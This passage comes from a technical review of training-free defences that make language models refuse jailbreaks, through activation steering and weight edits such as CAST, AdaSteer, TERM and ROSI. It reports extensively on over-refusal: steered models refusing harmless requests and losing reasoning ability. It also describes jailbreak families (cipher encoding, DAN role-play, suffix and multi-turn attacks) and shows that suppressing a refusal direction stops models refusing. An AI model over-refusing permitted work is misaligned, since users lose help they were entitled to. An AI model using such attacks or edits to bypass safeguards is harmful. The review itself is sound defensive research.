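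The contrast has to isolate refusal from everything else that differs between the texts. *PatchBench* (2026), a study of the side effects of changing activations, pairs 100 harmless prompts with openings that either refuse or comply. Since both kinds of opening follow the same prompts, the prompts' subject matter largely cancels out. Instead of simple subtraction, it uses principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the paired activations vary most. It then tests values of $\alpha$ on separate prompts and chooses the one that produces the most refusals while keeping the model's answers coherent.

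Steering with such a vector takes little time. Assogba and colleagues found that adding one vector at one layer took less than a tenth of a millisecond per token.

### Why a fixed push also hits harmless prompts

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first tracks how close the model is to refusing, and the second tracks how harmful the request is. The model refuses when the first number exceeds 4. The refusing examples average (6, 1) and the compliant ones (0, 1), so $v = (6, 0)$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, steering adds 3 to the first number of every prompt's activation.

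| Prompt | Before steering | After a fixed push | With a condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | (6, 7), refuses | (9, 7), refuses | (9, 7), refuses |
| Same request in a jailbreak | (2, 7), complies | (5, 7), refuses | (5, 7), refuses |
| "How can I kill a Python process?" | (3, 1), answers | (6, 1), refuses | (3, 1), answers |
| Request for a cake recipe | (0, 1), answers | (3, 1), answers | (0, 1), answers |

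The push stops the jailbreak, but the model also refuses a harmless programming question. A smaller $\alpha$ doesn't help, because the jailbreak crosses the threshold only after a push of more than 2, while the programming question crosses it after a push of more than 1.

The general reason is simple. Xiong and colleagues describe refusal as a threshold on a score $w \cdot h$, where $w$ is a direction the model is sensitive to. Steering changes the score to

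$$w \cdot (h + \alpha v) = w \cdot h + \alpha\,(w \cdot v) ,$$

and the added term is the same for every prompt. In this simplified picture, a fixed push does nothing except lower the threshold for refusing. It cannot separate a jailbreak from a harmless prompt that lies closer to refusal.

### Conditions and adjustable strengths

The last column of the table shows one repair, which is to push only if the second number exceeds 4. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) introduced this idea under the name CAST. The operator builds a second vector $c$, the condition vector, from pairs of safe and unsafe prompts, and measures how closely a new prompt's activation points the same way:

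$$\cos(h, c) = \frac{h \cdot c}{\lVert h \rVert\, \lVert c \rVert} .$$

CAST adds the refusal vector only if this value falls on the chosen side of a threshold. An operator can combine several conditions, or reverse one so that the model refuses everything outside a single subject.

*C-ΔΘ* (2026), which includes CAST in its comparisons, checks the condition only while the model reads the prompt, to save computation. It searches the first 15 layers for the layer and threshold that separate harmful from harmless prompts with the highest F1 score. F1 combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that are flagged.

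The condition is in effect an input filter that reads activations, and like any filter it can misclassify prompts. *AlphaSteer* (2025) reports that models with CAST scored 0% on GSM8K and on a harder mathematics test. Most of the mathematics problems resembled harmful requests when compared with the condition vector, so Llama 3.1 8B refused them. Tuning on harmful and everyday prompts would not reveal such an error unless the everyday prompts included mathematics.

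The condition can also fire too rarely. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) used CAST to reduce toxic language, a different task from stopping jailbreaks. With a strict condition, increasing the steering strength had little effect because the steering was seldom applied. On Gemma 2 2B, CAST removed little toxicity but did not reduce capability. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, it lowered MMLU scores and made the text less fluent. It did better on the 7B version of Qwen 2.5, perhaps because a larger model's activations carry more information about the prompt.

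An on-off condition also leaves the strength fixed. In the two-number example, a stronger jailbreak at (−2, 7) would need a push of more than 6, and a push of 3 would leave it unrefused. *AdaSteer* (2025) therefore sets the strength separately for each input, along two directions:

$$h' = h + \lambda_r v_{\text{RD}} + \lambda_h v_{\text{HD}} .$$

Here $v_{\text{RD}}$ is a rejection direction, $v_{\text{HD}}$ is a harmfulness direction, and the coefficients depend on where the input lies along both directions. The method relies on what its paper calls the Rejection Law, the observation that the further an input lies from refusal, the larger the $\lambda_r$ needed to make the model refuse. Harmless inputs can also lie far from refusal, as the cake recipe at (0, 1) does, so the method uses the harmfulness direction to distinguish them from harmful ones.

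### Changing fewer numbers, or only extreme ones

Another way to limit the damage is to change less of the activation. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Antidote*, adjust only a sparse part of the model's internal representation. In symbols,

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(m \odot v) ,$$

where the mask $m$ contains a one for each number to change and a zero for each to leave alone, and $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The operator sets the balance between safety and usefulness at run time. In the two-number example the vector was already sparse, and the programming question still crossed the threshold. So sparsity can protect unrelated abilities, but it doesn't by itself prevent over-refusal.

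*Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (2024) proposes Activation Boundary Defense, which is based on a different account of jailbreaks. The paper argues that a jailbreak moves activations outside the region where the model's safety training works, and that the largest shifts occur in the low and middle layers. Earlier work had placed the start of this process in the middle layers. The defence applies a penalty that pulls straying activations back towards the region. For example, if an activation normally stays between −4 and 4, a value of 9 is pulled back strongly and a value of 2 hardly at all, so the activations from a typical harmless prompt should be nearly unchanged.

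Nobody can measure the boundary directly, so the method finds its settings by Bayesian optimisation, which tries a few combinations of layers and penalties and uses the results to choose the next ones. The search works without gradients from the model but needs a good set of attacks to tune against.

In *TERM*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three of these methods against the same seven kinds of jailbreak. They measured over-refusal on XSTest and a similar set of harmless prompts. The table lists average attack success, then over-refusal.

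| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 61.9% / 5.6% | 58.6% / 5.0% | 69.7% / 13.7% |
| CAST | 36.6% / 5.0% | 58.0% / 4.4% | 65.9% / 18.1% |
| Jailbreak Antidote | 23.4% / 8.6% | 30.4% / 6.8% | 58.4% / 16.7% |
| AdaSteer | 8.1% / 2.1% | 8.3% / 8.9% | 14.1% / 7.2% |

CAST barely helped on two of the three models. Attacks that encode the request in a cipher always succeeded against CAST on all three, probably because a condition fitted to plain requests doesn't fire on encoded ones. Jailbreak Antidote more than halved attack success on Llama, but on Gemma it reduced attack success much less and raised over-refusal.

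AdaSteer did far better than CAST, and on Llama and Gemma it also reduced over-refusal. An attacker who picked the best of the seven attacks would still have succeeded 18% to 25% of the time, depending on the model. Dang and colleagues were comparing these methods with their own, so the methods' developers might have tuned them better. Even so, the gap between CAST and AdaSteer is large enough to suggest that adjustable steering strength matters a lot.

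### One amplified feature in Phi-3 Mini

O'Brien and colleagues looked for a more precise target than a difference of averages. Individual numbers in an activation vector rarely stand for one concept, because the model represents many more concepts than it has numbers. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It consists of an encoder $E$, which turns an activation $x$ into a much longer vector $z$ made up mostly of zeros, and a decoder $D$, which rebuilds the activation from it:

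$$z = E(x), \qquad \hat{x} = D(z) .$$

Each entry of $z$ is called a feature. Researchers train the autoencoder to make $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible while using only a few features at a time, in the hope that each feature will come to stand for one recognisable thing. To steer, they fix one feature at a chosen value $c$ and decode the result:

$$h' = D(z \text{ with } z_i = c) + (x - \hat{x}) .$$

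The last term adds back whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

This kind of steering requires training the autoencoder but not the language model, so it is training-free only in the loose sense. For Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, training the autoencoder took about two billion tokens of text and a week on one Nvidia A100 graphics processor. The autoencoder had 24,576 features, of which 32 could be active on any token.

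O'Brien and colleagues looked for a refusal feature by recording the 52 features that were active while the model refused a single request to make a weapon. They amplified each one on 250 test prompts and chose the one that most increased refusals of unsafe requests. They then measured refusals on WildGuard's test prompts, many of which are jailbreaks. They tested multi-turn attacks by having GPT-4o lead the model towards five harmful goals in conversations of up to ten turns.

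| Phi-3 Mini | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K | Multi-turn attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% | 55.9% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% | 29.4% |
| Feature set to 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% | 42.7% |
| Feature set to 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% | 32.6% |
| Feature set to 12 on flagged prompts only | 85.9% | 9.1% | 66.2% | 84.7% | Not tested |

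At the higher setting, the model refused almost every unsafe prompt, but it also refused two thirds of the safe ones, and its score on school mathematics fell by more than half. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the benchmark answers, so over-refusal can't explain the lower score. The model gave more wrong answers, and on multiple-choice questions it became strongly biased towards option C.

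The damage also does not seem specific to refusal. When the researchers instead amplified a feature for philosophy, scores fell by as much or more, and the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Running activations through the autoencoder without changing any feature had little effect on scores, so the harm came from forcing a feature to a high value on every token. The trade-off was similar but milder in a test on Llama 3.1 8B, where refusals of unsafe prompts rose from 60% to 80% while GSM8K scores fell from 79% to 61%.

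The headline figures come from the most aggressive feature at its highest setting, and gentler choices harm performance less. A second feature, also set to 12, raised refusals of unsafe prompts to 79% and left GSM8K at 77%. Setting both features to 4 cut the success rate of gibberish suffixes tuned on the unsteered Phi-3 Mini from 54% to 13%, with MMLU at 65.8% and GSM8K slightly improved. Attackers who tuned their suffixes on the steered model might do better. An attack in which another language model kept rewriting the request in response to the answers still succeeded 87% of the time at a setting of 4, and only the damaging setting of 12 cut that to 10%.

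The system prompt did slightly better than steering on multi-turn attacks, with almost no loss in benchmark scores. But its three-point lead is weak evidence, because an appendix gives an attack success rate of 71% for what appears to be the same system prompt, 42 points higher than in this comparison. O'Brien and colleagues attribute such differences to the difficulty of using a language model as judge.

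In the table's last row, a classifier checked each prompt, and steering was applied only to those it flagged. The same team made the classifier and the WildGuard test prompts, so the classifier was tested on the kind of prompt it was built for. It was also used to determine which responses counted as refusals. An operator with a good enough classifier could also block the flagged prompts outright. O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering for borderline prompts, where the classifier is unsure, which seems a more useful way to combine the two.

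### Many features instead of one

Assogba and colleagues argue that earlier attempts failed because they relied on a handful of features. In their own experiments, strong protection often required tens or hundreds of them. Their method, CC-Delta, also selects features differently. It compares the features of a harmful request on its own with those of the same request inside a jailbreak template, using only the words they share. A statistical test keeps only the features that shift consistently across many such pairs. Steering then adds the average shift back to the selected features.

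Removing either the word matching or the statistical test made the model lose more utility for the same gain in safety, and removing both made it safe but nearly useless. However, the selected features are hard to interpret. One of the top-ranked features responds to text about free speech, and others respond to text about musicians or the market for healthy drinks.

CC-Delta uses autoencoders that other researchers have trained and published, so an operator with a supported model has nothing to train. For fixed settings, the method is ordinary steering with a better-chosen $v$: it adds one precomputed vector to the activations. The autoencoder is needed only to compute that vector.

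Assogba and colleagues built the vector from 2,020 pairs that covered five template attacks. They tested it on those five and seven other attacks, six of which rewrite the request completely. Their safety score is 100 minus the average harmfulness of the answers. To compare methods fairly, they picked each one's safest setting among those that reduced MMLU, instruction-following and fluency scores by no more than ten points each. The table also includes two defences without such settings: a safety reminder in the prompt and OpenAI's moderation filter on the input.

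| Safety score | No defence | Reminder | Ordinary steering | CC-Delta | Input filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 | 60.1 | 60.4 | 63.3 | 82.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 | 63.8 | 70.1 | 70.5 | 84.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 77.3 | 67.4 | 74.1 | 82.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.3 | 64.1 | 57.3 | 70.4 | 78.9 |

CC-Delta beat ordinary steering on every model, though by less than a point on Gemma 2 9B. It kept MMLU scores within three points of the original model's, which answers part of O'Brien and colleagues' objection, but instruction-following scores fell by seven to nine points. On Llama, a written reminder improved safety more, with no measurable loss in performance.

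The filter did best on all four models. Assogba and colleagues assumed that the filter caused no loss of quality, since it leaves the model unchanged, and they did not count the harmless requests it would block. They stress that CC-Delta can reach higher safety than the filter if the operator accepts a greater loss of quality. At its strongest settings, CC-Delta scored about 99 on every model, but the answers to harmful prompts were mostly incoherent.

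They also ran an attack in which a language model uses the target's replies to refine the prompt over up to twenty attempts. This cut the undefended models' safety scores to around 20. With the ten-point limit on losses, CC-Delta raised them to between 25 and 36, while the moderation filter on the input reached between 36 and 39. With a 25-point limit, CC-Delta scored 63 to 68 on three models and 34 on Gemma 2 9B, while ordinary steering scored between 18 and 48. The attacker in this test adapts to the replies without knowing that the model is steered, so someone who had studied the defence could be harder to stop.

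### Steering without a direction

TERM, the method that Dang and colleagues propose, does without both an autoencoder and a steering vector. It relies on attention, the mechanism by which a model gives each earlier token a weight when it processes a new one. The weights $p_i$ over $K$ tokens add up to one, and their normalised entropy

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log K} \sum_{i} p_i \log p_i$$

is 0 when all the weight falls on one token and 1 when it is spread evenly.

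TERM first measures the entropy at the end of the prompt, $H_{\text{base}}$. As the model writes, it keeps measuring the entropy over the most recent tokens, $H_t$, and looks for a rise beyond a small margin $\delta$:

$$\Delta H_t = H_t - H_{\text{base}} - \delta .$$

It converts this difference into a value $\eta_t$ between 0 and 1 and keeps a running average, so that a lasting change counts for more than a brief one:

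$$C_t = \rho\, C_{t-1} + (1 - \rho)\, \eta_t .$$

Finally, it rescales what one layer adds to the residual stream. If the layer would have added $R$, it now adds $\omega_t R$, where

$$\omega_t = 1 - \beta C_t , \quad \text{but never less than } -1 .$$

With $\beta = 2$, for example, $C_t = 0.1$ leaves 80% of the layer's contribution in place. At $C_t = 0.8$ the factor is −0.6, so the contribution changes sign and shrinks to 60% of its original size.

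In the same seven-attack test, TERM reduced average attack success to 3.0% on Llama 3.1, 1.6% on Qwen 2.5 and 10.7% on Gemma 2. Over-refusal fell from the undefended models' levels to 1.4%, 0.6% and 6.8%. A judge comparing answers to ordinary instructions preferred the defended models about half the time, so there was no clear loss of quality. Llama 3.1 ran at 94% of its undefended speed.

These are the best results for any steering method here, but it is not obvious why the method works. Dang and colleagues say that a rise in entropy does not in itself indicate harm, since harmless answers can produce it too. When they measured the results afterwards, activations for harmful prompts had moved towards refusal, while those for harmless prompts had moved away from it.

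The balance between blocking attacks and avoiding over-refusal also looks delicate. Removing the comparison to the prompt's own entropy raised over-refusal on Llama from 1.4% to 78%. Attacks succeeded 58% of the time when the layer's contribution could not reverse. Moderate changes to the numerical settings, however, made little difference.

The gains were smaller on some newer models. On Qwen 3.5 9B, attack success was already low and fell from 5.4% to 4.4%. On Qwen 3 8B, it started much higher but fell only from 33.3% to 31.6%. On the smaller Qwen 3 1.7B, however, it fell from 55.4% to 13.0%. Dang and colleagues leave adaptive and multi-turn attacks to future work. An attacker who knew the method would presumably look for prompts that keep the entropy from rising, and nobody has yet measured how hard these are to find.

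### Side effects of steering for other purposes

Companies also steer models for reasons unrelated to safety, such as tone or format. Xiong and colleagues tested whether this weakens refusals. To make models more compliant, they built one vector from 100 harmless instructions paired with refusing and compliant openings. They built a second from 400 examples to encourage answers in JSON, a format that other software can read. They applied each vector to Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. The attacker saw only the answers and had no control over the steering.

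Both vectors worked as intended. Gemma's refusals of harmless prompts fell from 18% to 1%, and valid JSON answers from Llama 2 rose from 61% to 74%. But the models also became easier to misuse. Compliance steering raised the share of plain harmful requests that Llama 3 answered from 2% to 38.5%, and JSON steering raised Llama 2's share from 0% to 11.5%, even though the JSON vector was unrelated to safety.

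Steering also made jailbreaks more effective. An automated attack that combines several persuasion techniques succeeded on 77% of goals against the unsteered Llama 2. Compliance steering raised this to 95%, and JSON steering to nearly 89%. Two other attacks also succeeded more often against Llama 2 when it was steered, but the test had only 50 goals, so some of the differences amount to two or three prompts.

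Xiong and colleagues trace the effect to the first few words of the answer, where steering changes the model's word probabilities most. A model that would have opened with an apology opens with an agreeable phrase or a bracket instead, and the rest of the answer tends to follow from that opening. They also plotted the activations in two dimensions, where about 60% of the harmful prompts moved to the harmless side after steering. Flattening thousands of dimensions into two distorts distances, so that figure is only a rough illustration and is weaker evidence than the change in the opening words.

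Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, examined a wider range of vectors, for traits such as sycophancy, openness and a tendency to hallucinate, on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Depending on the trait and model, steering raised attack success by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. Steering a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards "self-awareness" raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 4% to 42%, and adding a simple template attack raised that share to 80%.

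A trait vector's effect depended on its angle to the refusal direction and was hard to predict from the trait's meaning. Vectors that pointed partly against the refusal direction made attacks easier, and those that pointed partly along it made them harder. Under one of the two template attacks, this overlap explained at least 85% of the variation in the vectors' effects in five of the six models, but almost none in the smallest.

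Li and colleagues then removed the overlap from each vector before using it. With $\hat{r}$ as the refusal direction, scaled to length one, the corrected vector is

$$v^{\perp} = v - (v \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r} .$$

Removing the overlap shrank the vectors' average effect on attack success by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. If overlap were the whole cause, the effect should have disappeared. Overlap is therefore much more useful for predicting which vectors are dangerous than for making them safe. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal may depend on several directions, of which they removed one, or that later layers may rebuild what the correction took out.

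The same result means that defenders can make a model considerably harder to jailbreak with a vector that points along the refusal direction. In the Qwen models that Li and colleagues checked, such a vector had the usual drawback of sharply increasing refusals of harmless requests. Xiong and colleagues had some early success with a different remedy for compliance steering, which was to include harmful prompts in the data used to produce the vector. They also advise developers to repeat their jailbreak tests with steering switched on, and again whenever they change the vector, layer or strength.

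## The case for editing the refusal direction into the weights

Steering has to act on every request. If one direction in activation space carries refusal, an operator could instead change the weights once, so that the model itself adds more of that direction to the residual stream. The operator can calculate the change with a formula, without any training. The edited model has the same size, structure and speed as the original.

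Editing the weights saves little time over steering, because steering adds little delay. Compatibility with fast serving software probably matters more. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) points out that such software relies on a fixed sequence of computations, which steering interrupts. An edit also stays in place whatever the prompt contains, whereas a safety reminder is useless against an attacker who controls the system message.

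*Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared a weight edit with steering and a system prompt on a different problem, models that lie when told to. The edit rescales 4% of the weights in each matrix, favouring those whose inputs are more active under instructions to lie than under instructions to tell the truth. It does not use the refusal direction. Across five small models, it raised the share of honest answers from 63.0% to 84.9%, compared with 78.7% for steering and 77.4% for a system prompt asking for honesty. Its lead over the best alternative was within the noise on two of the five models. Even so, a permanent edit can evidently compete with steering.

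### A single direction in 13 models

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They computed each model's refusal direction by subtracting its average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones. In every model, adding this direction made the model refuse even harmless requests, while suppressing it made the model stop refusing many harmful ones.

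Newer models behave similarly. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) measured a refusal-raising direction in each of eight models and added it to the activations for ordinary text. Refusal rose by 0.04 to 0.39 on a 0-to-1 scale, and adding half as much always raised it less. Random directions of the same size changed refusal by at most 0.02, so the increase comes from the particular direction and not from disturbing the model in general. The effect was weak in some models.

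### Several directions with much the same effect

Refusal turns out to involve more than one direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradient descent to search for whole regions of activation space in which every direction controls refusal. Each region is a cone, the set of all mixtures

$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0 ,$$

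of $N$ basic directions $b_i$ at right angles to one another. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Within the Qwen family, larger models supported cones of more dimensions.

Directions at right angles can still affect each other, because later layers mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore also searched for directions that stay unaffected when another is removed, and found several. An automated attack designed to weaken one of these succeeded 36% of the time. An edit that strengthens only the usual refusal direction may not prevent such attacks.

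Recognising harm and refusing also seem to be partly separate. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes work by Zhao and colleagues that found a harmfulness direction at the end of the user's instruction and a refusal direction at the tokens that follow it. Under some jailbreaks the harmfulness signal stays strong while refusal disappears. A direction computed from harmful and harmless requests may contain some of both the harmfulness and refusal directions.

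*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of incomplete questions and of requests that assume the model has a body. Most pairs had a cosine similarity of only 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Yet adding any of the 11 had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused. The style of refusal did change, with one direction making the model stress that it is not human and another producing short statements of confusion.

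Joad and colleagues explain this using a sparse autoencoder. They found that the 11 directions share a core of features and differ in a long tail of specialised ones. The single-direction account is therefore a workable approximation for a defender who only wants more refusals, but it is poor at predicting which requests the model will refuse.

### Multiplying compared with adding

A simple way to strengthen refusal is to multiply the part of each layer's output that lies along the refusal direction. Suppose that an output has two numbers and that the refusal direction is $r = (0, 1)$, so the second number measures refusal. The matrix $rr^{\top}$ picks out the refusal component, and $I$ leaves a vector unchanged. Multiplying the output $(3, 1)$ by $I + rr^{\top}$ therefore gives

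$$(I + rr^{\top})\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3\\2\end{pmatrix} .$$

The operator makes this permanent by replacing the layer's weight matrix $W$ with $(I + rr^{\top})W$. The table compares this edit with adding $r$ to every output.

| Original output | Multiplied by $I + rr^{\top}$ | With $r$ added |
|---|---|---|
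| (3, 1) | (3, 2) | (3, 2) |
| (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (3, 1) |
| (3, −1) | (3, −2) | (3, 0) |

Multiplying the refusal component does nothing when the component is zero, and pushes the model further from refusing when it is negative. This is a serious flaw in a defence against jailbreaks, which often work by weakening that component. Adding a constant always pushes the model towards refusal, but it does so equally for harmless requests, which is also the weakness of a fixed steering vector. Multiplication has little effect on a harmless request if its refusal component is near zero.

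*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) proposes a compromise, which is to subtract the average activation for neutral inputs and strengthen the remaining refusal component only if it is positive. This avoids the backfire in the last row of the table but does not help when a jailbreak has made the component negative. The method also needs an extra step while the model runs, because multiplying by a fixed matrix cannot treat positive and negative values differently.

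### Rank-One Safety Injection

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, propose the most direct defensive edit, Rank-One Safety Injection or ROSI. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests and record the activations, usually at the last token of the prompt.
2. At each layer, subtract the harmless average from the harmful average to get a candidate direction.
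3. Keep the candidate that produces the most refusals of harmful requests while hardly changing the model's word probabilities on harmless ones. Scale it to length one and call it $\hat{s}$.
4. Change every matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream to

$$W' = W + \alpha\, \hat{s}\, \bar{w}^{\top} ,$$

where $\bar{w}$ is the average of the rows of $W$ and $\alpha$ sets the strength.

The added matrix has rank one, which means that it can push the output only along a single line, here the line of $\hat{s}$. For an input $x$ the new output is

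$$W'x = Wx + \alpha\,(\bar{w}\cdot x)\,\hat{s} .$$

Abu Shairah and colleagues describe the result as a small, consistent push towards refusal, but the formula does not guarantee this. Because $\bar{w}$ is the average row of $W$, $\bar{w}\cdot x$ is the average of the entries in the original output, which can be negative. With $\hat{s} = (0, 1)$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the output $(3, 1)$ has an average of 2 and becomes $(3, 2)$. The output $(1, -3)$ has an average of −1 and becomes $(1, -3.5)$, which is further from refusal. ROSI therefore neither scales the output nor adds a constant to it, and only experiments can show whether the changes to all the matrices combine to push the model towards refusal.

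The edit mostly works. Abu Shairah and colleagues tested it on nine ordinary chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and later on a tenth with 32 billion. The table gives results for five of them before and after the edit. DAN is a set of role-play jailbreaks, and WildJailbreak is a harder, more varied set.

| Model | DAN success | WildJailbreak success | Harmless requests answered | MMLU |
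|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3% → 0.0% | 14.8% → 1.8% | 99.6% → 99.6% | 68.0% → 67.6% |
| Yi 6B | 52.0% → 15.3% | 89.4% → 44.6% | 99.6% → 97.7% | 61.6% → 61.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 36.0% → 7.0% | 91.8% → 58.8% | 98.6% → 91.4% | 45.8% → 45.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 40.3% → 11.7% | 90.7% → 36.7% | 100% → 99.0% | 71.8% → 71.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 32.3% → 5.0% | 81.2% → 43.9% | 100% → 99.4% | 78.8% → 78.9% |

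These are large gains for a change that needs 100 prompts and no training. But on each Qwen and Yi model in the table, more than a third of the WildJailbreak prompts still worked. The tests also used ready-made prompts, so they do not cover an attacker who adapts to the edited model. Abu Shairah and colleagues say ROSI should not serve as a standalone defence and recommend using it with guard models.

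The benchmark results look good but cover a narrow range of abilities. Across the nine models and six benchmarks, the largest drop was 4.4 points, on yes-or-no questions for the smallest model. None of the benchmarks requires several steps of written work, as GSM8K does, and amplifying a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini lowered its GSM8K scores more than its MMLU scores.

Abu Shairah and colleagues also edited four Dolphin models, which their developers had fine-tuned to ignore safety rules. Because these models rarely refuse, the researchers added a system prompt telling them to reject harmful requests, computed the refusal direction, and then removed the prompt. After the edit, the 8-billion-parameter Llama version refused 100% of plain harmful requests, up from 65.8%, but DAN jailbreaks still succeeded against it 82.3% of the time, down from 90.3%.

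The edit may also protect a model against later fine-tuning. Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on harmless instructions cut the share of harmful requests it refused from 99.8% to 82.7%. When the researchers applied ROSI first, the model still refused 98.6% after the same fine-tuning. Applying ROSI afterwards raised the rate only to 85.5%, so a company that expects somebody to fine-tune its model should make the edit beforehand.

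### Editing attention heads and neurons separately

ROSI treats every matrix in the same way, although some parts of a model contribute much more to refusal than others. Sun and colleagues instead edit each attention head and each neuron in the feed-forward layers separately. For a component with weights $W$ and a steering vector $v$, the change is

$$\Delta W = \lambda\, \hat{v}\, \hat{k}^{\top}, \qquad \hat{k} = \frac{W^{\top}v}{\lVert W^{\top}v\rVert} ,$$

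where $\hat{v}$ is $v$ scaled to length one. For an input $h$, the number $\hat{k}\cdot h$ is proportional to $v \cdot Wh$, which measures how far the component already pushes along $v$. The edit therefore multiplies the component's existing contribution, and $\lambda$ decides by how much and in which direction.

To set $\lambda$, Sun and colleagues compute the cosine similarity $g$ between $v$ and the component's output for an average input. With two settings $\tau$ and $c$, their formula amounts to

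$$\lambda = \mathrm{sign}(g)\,\frac{\max(|g| - \tau,\, 0)}{c} .$$

With $\tau = 0.1$ and $c = 0.4$, a component with $g = 0.5$ gets $\lambda = 1$ and contributes more to refusal. A component with $g = -0.3$ gets $\lambda = -0.5$, which reduces how much it suppresses refusal, and one with $g = 0.05$ is unchanged.

The negative $\lambda$ partly fixes the flaw in multiplication by reducing the influence of components that usually work against refusal. But the fix works only on average. If a jailbreak reverses the output of a component that normally supports refusal, the edit will amplify the reversed output.

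Sun and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B against two attacks that append an automatically generated suffix. Averaged over the two models, it beat the best steering method by 17.2% on refusals when both did equally well on mathematics, programming and common-sense questions, though on Mistral one ordinary steering method did about as well. The safety edits fell mainly on a few attention heads, which supports the idea that treating every component alike causes unnecessary damage.

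### ProFS and the removal of toxic directions

Si and colleagues class only one of the 27 methods they surveyed as parameter editing. Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024) designed that method, ProFS, to make models produce less toxic language, not to strengthen refusal. They describe it in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, where DPO stands for direct preference optimisation, a common way of training a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

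ProFS starts from pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences. At each of the model's later layers, it subtracts the activations for the non-toxic sentence from those for its toxic partner. It then removes from these differences the direction of the average non-toxic activation, which mostly represents common words and punctuation. A singular value decomposition finds the $k$ directions that account for most of what remains. With these directions as the columns of $V$, the edit is

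$$W' = (I - VV^{\top})\,W .$$

If the only toxic direction is $(0, 1)$, the edit turns outputs of $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$ both into $(3, 0)$. Because the sign does not matter, ProFS tolerates mislabelled data. Swapping the toxic and non-toxic labels of a pair reverses the sign of the difference vector but leaves it on the same line. In tests on GPT-2, mislabelling half the pairs had almost no effect.

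With 500 pairs, ProFS cut GPT-2's toxicity score from 48.0 to 26.8, while DPO with 2,000 pairs reached 36.4. ProFS slightly raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text, from 29.7 to 32.5. When Uppaal and colleagues skipped the step that protects common words, toxicity fell to 9.9, but perplexity rose to 94.9 and the model wrote nonsense. They warn that the method is very sensitive to which directions the operator removes.

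ProFS removes one kind of content from the model's outputs, whereas ROSI makes the model more likely to decline. The two strongest directions that ProFS found in GPT-2 corresponded mostly to swear words and insults. A phishing email can be written without either, so removing those directions would probably not stop the model from writing one. However, *A Data-Centric Approach for Safe and Secure Large Language Models* (2025) found that ProFS reduced jailbreaking as well as toxicity, though slightly less than the paper's own method, a separate model trained to rewrite text.

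### Over-refusal, and edits that reduce it

The main objection to strengthening refusal is over-refusal, for which Joad and colleagues give the clearest evidence. They used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each. Adding any of the 11 directions to Gemma 2 9B raised refusals to at least 92% of harmful prompts and at least 93% of harmless ones, so accuracy stayed at about 50%.

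Joad and colleagues conclude that such interventions are unsuitable as principled safety mechanisms. But their figures come from interventions strong enough to make the model refuse nearly everything, and a weaker edit might do better. ROSI's edited models still answered at least 91% of harmless instructions, and the larger ones at least 97%. Those were everyday instructions, far from the borderline prompts in XSTest, so the results don't show whether an edited model would still explain how to kill a Python process.

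A better-chosen direction can improve the balance. On XSTest, at the same level of over-refusal, the directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found by gradient descent produced more refusals of harmful requests than the usual difference of averages did. However, because the search uses gradients, the method is not training-free in the strict sense.

Edits can also aim to reduce false refusals. Abu Shairah and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Wang and colleagues that does this by removing a single vector. It is hard to find a vector for false refusals that isn't also needed for justified ones. When Joad and colleagues removed a direction computed from refusals of harmless XSTest prompts, Gemma 2 9B stopped refusing 4% of the harmful prompts it had refused before, Llama 3 8B 33%, and an older 7-billion-parameter Qwen model 74%. An edit that barely weakens one model's protection may remove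 most of another's, so an operator has to test it on harmful requests as well as harmless ones.

### Small samples, large models and reasoning models

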